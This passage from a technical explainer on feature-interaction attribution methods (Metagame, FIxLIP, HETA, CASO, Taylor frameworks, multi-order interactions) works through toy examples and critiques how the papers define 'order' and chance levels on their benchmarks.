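In the bivariate version, the scores for each target feature sum to the whole output of 10, not to that feature's attribution. Half of x₁ also appears as an influence of feature 1 on feature 2, although x₁ has nothing to do with feature 2. That half would remain even if I = 0.

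In the last row, the Metagame starts from a method that multiplies each feature's value by the slope at the input. The pair scores contain no leakage, but all the scores sum to 28 for an output of 10, because the Metagame inherits the faults of the method it starts from.

### The four-image pointing test

For CLIP, Baniecki and colleagues adapt the construction by treating the words as players and using the attribution of one image patch as the value function. This gives each word its own map of the image. They apply this to three order-1 methods, including Grad-ECLIP, which makes a heatmap from the gradients of the similarity score.

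The FIxLIP paper tests pair scores on two-by-two grids of photographs of four different things, such as a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop. The caption names one to four of them. A score between a word and the matching photograph counts as correct if it is positive, and a score between a word and any other photograph counts as correct if it is negative. The result is the total absolute value of the correct scores divided by that of all scores. The table shows the averages for CLIP ViT-B/16, the model with 196 patches, on 50 grids for each of 40 captions.

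| Method | Order | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Metagame with Grad-ECLIP | 2 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Attention | 1 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Metagame with Attention | 2 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| MaskCLIP | 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Metagame with MaskCLIP | 2 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
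| FIxLIP | 2 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| exCLIP | 2 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The order-1 methods fall to 0.25 with four objects, and they must, because an order-1 map is the same for every word. The papers give 0.25 as the level of chance. If a map contains only positive scores, with a share q₁ on the first photograph, q₂ on the second, and so on, then these are also the shares it places correctly for each word in turn. With k words, their average is at most 1/k, because the shares sum to at most 1. The ceiling is therefore 0.50 for two objects and 0.33 for three, and Grad-ECLIP comes close to it with 0.43 and 0.31. For four objects the result is exactly 0.25, however good or bad the map is.

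So the columns for two or more objects mainly measure a method's attribution order. They confirm that matching words to photographs requires pair scores, but they show little about how well Grad-ECLIP does what an order-1 method can do.

The comparison is fairer with one object, because a single map is enough. In that case, the order-1 Attention method scores 0.77, slightly above FIxLIP and well above exCLIP. The Metagame versions still do better, but with only one word the game has one player, so the word's score is the map with the word minus the map without it. MaskCLIP's rise from 0.30 to 0.86 therefore comes from subtracting a baseline and involves no interaction between words.

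The subtraction also introduces negative scores, which raise a method's result on the test when they fall on the wrong photographs. By the formula in the FIxLIP paper, random scores with random signs would get about 0.5 on average, so 0.25 is the wrong chance level for methods that produce both positive and negative scores.

The ranking of the order-2 methods depends on the encoder. With four objects, exCLIP scored 0.92 and FIxLIP 0.86 on a CLIP model with larger patches. On the much larger MetaCLIP-2, exCLIP and the Metagame with Attention tied at 0.86. On a version of Google's SigLIP-2, exCLIP scored 0.48 and FIxLIP 0.80.

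The test also assumes that the encoder matches each word with the right photograph. If the encoder confuses the koala with the fish, a faithful explanation should score badly. Since the captions only list objects, the test does not show whether pair scores can explain how an encoder handles a phrase such as "the dog to the left of the ball".

### Concept maps and language models

The Metagame can also improve an order-1 method. ConceptAttention maps where an image generator places listed concepts such as "cat" or "sofa", but each concept's map depends on which others are listed. Baniecki and colleagues average a concept's map over subsets of the list, as a Shapley value does. In photographs with several labelled objects, the averaging raised the share of object pixels that the maps assigned correctly from 61% to 80% on Pascal VOC and from 57% to 71% on COCO.

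There is much less evidence for language models. Baniecki and colleagues wrote 21 prompts for Google's Gemma 3 models and marked two to four interacting pairs of tokens in each, such as "honey" and "butter" in a question about whether a recipe is vegan. They started from AttnLRP, an order-1 method that passes scores backwards through the network. The Metagame ranked the marked pairs higher than AttnLRP did.

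In a prompt about a chest scan, the presence of "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", while the presence of "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". A single score for the pair would have hidden this difference in sign.

The setup of the comparison favours the Metagame, however. To rank pairs with AttnLRP, the researchers added the two tokens' scores and then took the absolute value, so a pair with large but opposite scores ranked low. They chose this rule deliberately, because an order-1 method misses such pairs. They also chose the prompts and the pairs, and did not test whether masking a highly ranked pair changes the model's answer. They describe the analysis as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts.

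## Methods where "order" counts something else

The Metagame raises the order of an attribution method, replacing a list of feature scores with a table of pair scores. Several other methods are called "second-order" or "higher-order" but still return one score per feature. In these methods, "order" counts derivatives, powers or changed inputs, while k is the number of features in the largest set that can have its own score.

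A reader who confuses the two may think a method reports interactions when it is only sensitive to them. The Shapley value, for example, is sensitive to interactions because it averages over contexts of every size, but its order is 1.

### Second derivatives in HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, introduce a method for explaining why a language model predicted a particular next token. They describe it as capturing "second-order interactions". It gives each earlier token i the score

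Mᵢ × (βSᵢ + γKᵢ).

Mᵢ is the token's share of the attention that flows through the network to the position of the prediction. Sᵢ measures curvature, using second derivatives of the predicted token's log-probability. Kᵢ measures how much masking token i changes the model's predicted probabilities. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 in the main experiments.

Each score in the HETA paper belongs to one input token, so k = 1. The paper writes the score with an arrow from token i to the predicted token, which makes it look like a directed pair score, but the predicted token is the output being explained, not a second feature that one could mask.

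The Hessian contains information about pairs, because it has a block of second derivatives for every pair of tokens. Integrated Hessians uses such derivatives to score each pair. HETA reduces them to one number per token, for which Pramanik and colleagues give two formulas. The formula in the main text uses only the block that pairs a token with itself, while the one in the appendix adds up the absolute values in all of the token's blocks.

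Suppose each token is a single number and the log-probability is x₁x₂ + x₃²/2. The curvature terms are then as follows.

| Formula for Sᵢ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own block only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All blocks | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first formula does not capture the interaction between tokens 1 and 2, although the masking term Kᵢ may still depend on it. The second formula captures the interaction but gives tokens 1 and 2 the same value as token 3, which interacts with nothing.

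Pramanik and colleagues say that the scores approximately sum to the change in log-probability if interactions between tokens are negligible. This condition excludes the effects that would justify calling the method second-order. Even without interactions, the claim is doubtful because the shares Mᵢ sum to 1, so the scores add up to a weighted average of the terms in brackets, not their total.

They use second derivatives because the slope can be zero at an input even when a larger change would affect the output. Their example is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0), but the function is flat around that point, so its second derivatives there are also zero.

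HETA did better than nine other methods on tests with four language models. One test used 2,000 texts that each joined an irrelevant story passage to a science passage containing the answer to a question. It measured the share of the total score on the relevant tokens minus the share on the story. With GPT-J, HETA scored 4.80 and the next best method scored 3.60. Since the shares sum to 1, their difference cannot exceed 1, so the published figures must be on some other scale.

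An ablation, which tests a method with parts removed, gives only limited evidence of what HETA's second derivatives contribute, because none of the six versions compared removed only the curvature term. On a measure of faithfulness to the model, the full method scored 9.78, curvature alone scored 2.89, and curvature with masking but without the attention shares scored 4.31. The tests also evaluate rankings or totals of single-token scores, so a good result would not show that HETA can identify interacting pairs.

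### Context-aware second-order explanations

In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) explain an image classifier by looking for a small change to the image that increases the loss, a measure of the classifier's error, as much as possible. Each pixel's score is the size of the change to it. Their first-order method, CAFO, estimates the loss from its slopes at the image, and their second-order method, CASO, also uses the Hessian. Both penalise large changes and changes to many pixels.

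They also use k, but for the largest number of features that may change together. When k is above 1, the search can account for features that matter in combination. The explanation is still a map with one value per feature, so its attribution order is 1.

A small invented example shows how the Hessian affects the scores. Let x₁ and x₂ be changes to two pixels, and suppose the loss near the image is x₁ + (x₁ + x₂)²/2. With a penalty of 2(x₁² + x₂²) on large changes, and none on the number of pixels changed, the methods give these scores:

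| Loss and method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Curved loss, CAFO | 0.25 | 0 |
| Curved loss, CASO | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Linear loss 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, either method | 0.375 | 0.125 |

CASO gives pixel 2 a score only because of its interaction with pixel 1. But the linear loss in the last row has no interactions and gets the same scores, so a reader who sees only the scores can't tell the two cases apart.

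For many images, the Hessian barely changes even these single scores. Singla and colleagues prove that when a ReLU network chooses among many classes and is very confident, the Hessian has approximately one important direction, which is nearly parallel to the slope. CAFO and CASO then give nearly proportional scores if there is no penalty on the number of pixels changed. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the two methods agreed closely when the network was confident and less closely when it was not.

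A ReLU network's class scores are piecewise linear, so the curvature in this Hessian comes from the step that converts the scores into a loss. Even a linear classifier can therefore have nonzero second derivatives for pairs of pixels. *SmoothHess* (2023), which presents a Hessian-based method for finding feature interactions in ReLU networks, notes that this piecewise linearity prevents the technique behind CASO from being used on the class scores themselves. It also notes that its aim differs from that of CAFO and CASO, which were motivated in large part by producing a vector of feature importances. Two methods can therefore both use a Hessian and have different attribution orders.

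### The degree of a Taylor term

In a Taylor expansion, the order of a term is its total degree, the sum of its exponents. Both x₁² and x₁x₂ are second-order terms, but only x₁x₂ involves two features.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, call terms such as x₁² independent and terms such as x₁x₂ interactive. They divide the interactive terms among the features involved, so each feature gets one score.

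The distinction also applies to higher degrees. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, give the example of a face-recognition term that multiplies the square of an eye variable by a nose variable and a mouth variable. The term has degree 4 but involves only three features. They prove that a set's Möbius coefficient is the sum of all the Taylor terms that involve exactly the features in that set.

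Take the invented model x₁ + 2x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 4x₁²x₂ at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero.

| Degree | Feature 1 alone | The pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The column totals are the Möbius coefficients. No effect in this model involves more than two features, so an interaction attribution with k = 2 can report all of them. A Taylor expansion that stops at order 2, however, leaves out 4 of the pair's total of 7.

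The 2023 study shows that fourteen attribution methods, including the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients, all distribute independent and interaction effects among single features. They differ in the shares they assign. To illustrate this, Deng and colleagues use a toy classifier that recognises a study room with the score

3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book,

where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 otherwise. With all three objects present, the output is 5. The Shapley value gives 3.67 to the book and 0.67 each to the desk and the lamp. Occlusion, which removes one object at a time, gives 5, 2 and 2. It counts the three-way interaction once for each object, so its scores sum to 9.

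Multiplying each variable by its slope at the input also gives 5, 2 and 2. This method uses only first derivatives, but it is still sensitive to interactions, because the slope for the book is 3 + 2 × desk × lamp, which depends on the other objects. None of these sets of scores shows that the desk and the lamp matter only in combination with each other and the book.

### Multi-order interactions and context size

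Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University uses "order" for the number of other features present when measuring a pair's interaction. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, define the interaction of order m as

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = the average of Δᵢⱼ(T) over all contexts T of exactly m features,

where Δᵢⱼ(T) is the pair's discrete derivative and T contains neither i nor j. The order m ranges from 0 to n − 2, but each score always belongs to a pair, so k = 2. Averaging over m gives the Shapley interaction index. For "never" and "fails" in the three-word example, the interaction is 4 at m = 0 and 7 at m = 1, and the average is again 5.5.

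A strong interaction at a high m may involve only a few features. The model x₁x₂ has an interaction of 1 between its two features at every m, however many irrelevant features the input contains. If the model instead outputs 1 only when all n features are present, every pair has an interaction of 0 for m < n − 2 and 1 at m = n − 2. A change in the score as m increases is therefore better evidence than a high score at a single m that an interaction involves more features.

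The scores also decompose the output exactly:

v(N) = v(∅) + Σ [v({i}) − v(∅)] + Σ 2(n − 1 − m) / [n(n − 1)] × I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j),

where N is the set of all features, the first sum runs over single features, and the second runs over unordered pairs and all values of m. In the three-word example, this gives "never" and "fails" a total of (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 7 = 5, and gives each of the other two pairs 1. These are the Shapley–Taylor scores at k = 2. In general, the decomposition splits each order-2 Shapley–Taylor pair score by context size.

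The group's main finding is that interactions in neural networks tend to be strong when m is below about 0.1n or above about 0.9n, and weak when m is near 0.5n. They measure strength as the average absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾ over pairs and inputs. Deng and colleagues first found this U-shaped pattern in image classifiers and in networks for tabular data. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* also finds the pattern in vision transformers, language models and networks for 3D shapes, and shows that it appears early in training.

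The proposed explanation is that there are many more contexts of medium size. For a pair among 20 features, there is one context with m = 0, one with m = 18, and 48,620 with m = 9. Assuming that the training signals from different contexts average to zero, the study proves that the learning strength at order m is proportional to (n − m − 1) divided by the square root of the number of contexts. But to match the measured curves, it replaces n with a much smaller effective number of features.

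The averaging in the definition could also produce a U shape without any learning. Suppose a model returned an independent random number for every masked input. The derivatives of a pair in different contexts would be independent, and averaging 48,620 of them would make the typical interaction about 220 times smaller at m = 9 than at m = 0. The pattern may still reflect something about trained networks, but the average at medium m can be weak even when the interactions in individual contexts are strong, because interactions with opposite signs cancel.

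The group also trained networks to favour particular values of m. Networks that favoured small contexts generalised better and were more robust to adversarial attacks, while those that favoured large contexts fitted the training data better. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025), from the same group, also reports that low-order interactions generalise better, but it defines order as the number of features in the interacting set rather than the size of the context around a pair.

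### How many inputs must change

*Influence Decompositions For Neural Network Attribution* (2021) bases order on the number of inputs changed together to alter a classification, because changing only a few at a time can miss important properties of a network. The paper tests its framework on synthetic examples and compares it with existing methods on networks for handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs.

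When order counts the inputs that must change to flip a prediction, it can differ from the size of an interaction. Suppose two words are present and a classifier returns 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". If it needs both words to return 1, removing either one changes the class, so the order is 1. If either word is enough, changing the class requires removing both, so the order is 2. Both models have a pair interaction, with a Möbius coefficient of 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

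Changing a classifier's output can require changing several features even when the underlying score has no interactions. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and the class is positive if the score is above 0.5. At the input (1, 1, 1), the class changes only if all three features are set to zero. Because the score is additive, the dependence between the features comes from the cut-off.

The framework can give each input a score for how much it relies on coordinated changes. Each score belongs to one input, so k = 1 in this use, no matter how many inputs have to change together.

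### Which features each score belongs to

The difference matters when correcting a model, as in the altered trolley problem, where four words interacted. A method that uses second derivatives to give each word one score could rank all four highly, but the scores would not show that the words had to be replaced together. Checking which features each score belongs to is therefore a safer way to find a method's attribution order than relying on its name.

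| Method or framework | What "order" counts | What has its own score | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | Derivatives of the log-probability | One token | 1 |
| CASO | Derivatives of the loss | One pixel or other feature | 1 |
| Taylor frameworks | Total degree of a term | One feature, after the terms are divided | 1 |
| Multi-order interactions | Other features present | A pair, at each context size | 2 |
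| Influence decomposition | Inputs changed together to alter the class | One input, when used for attribution | 1 |
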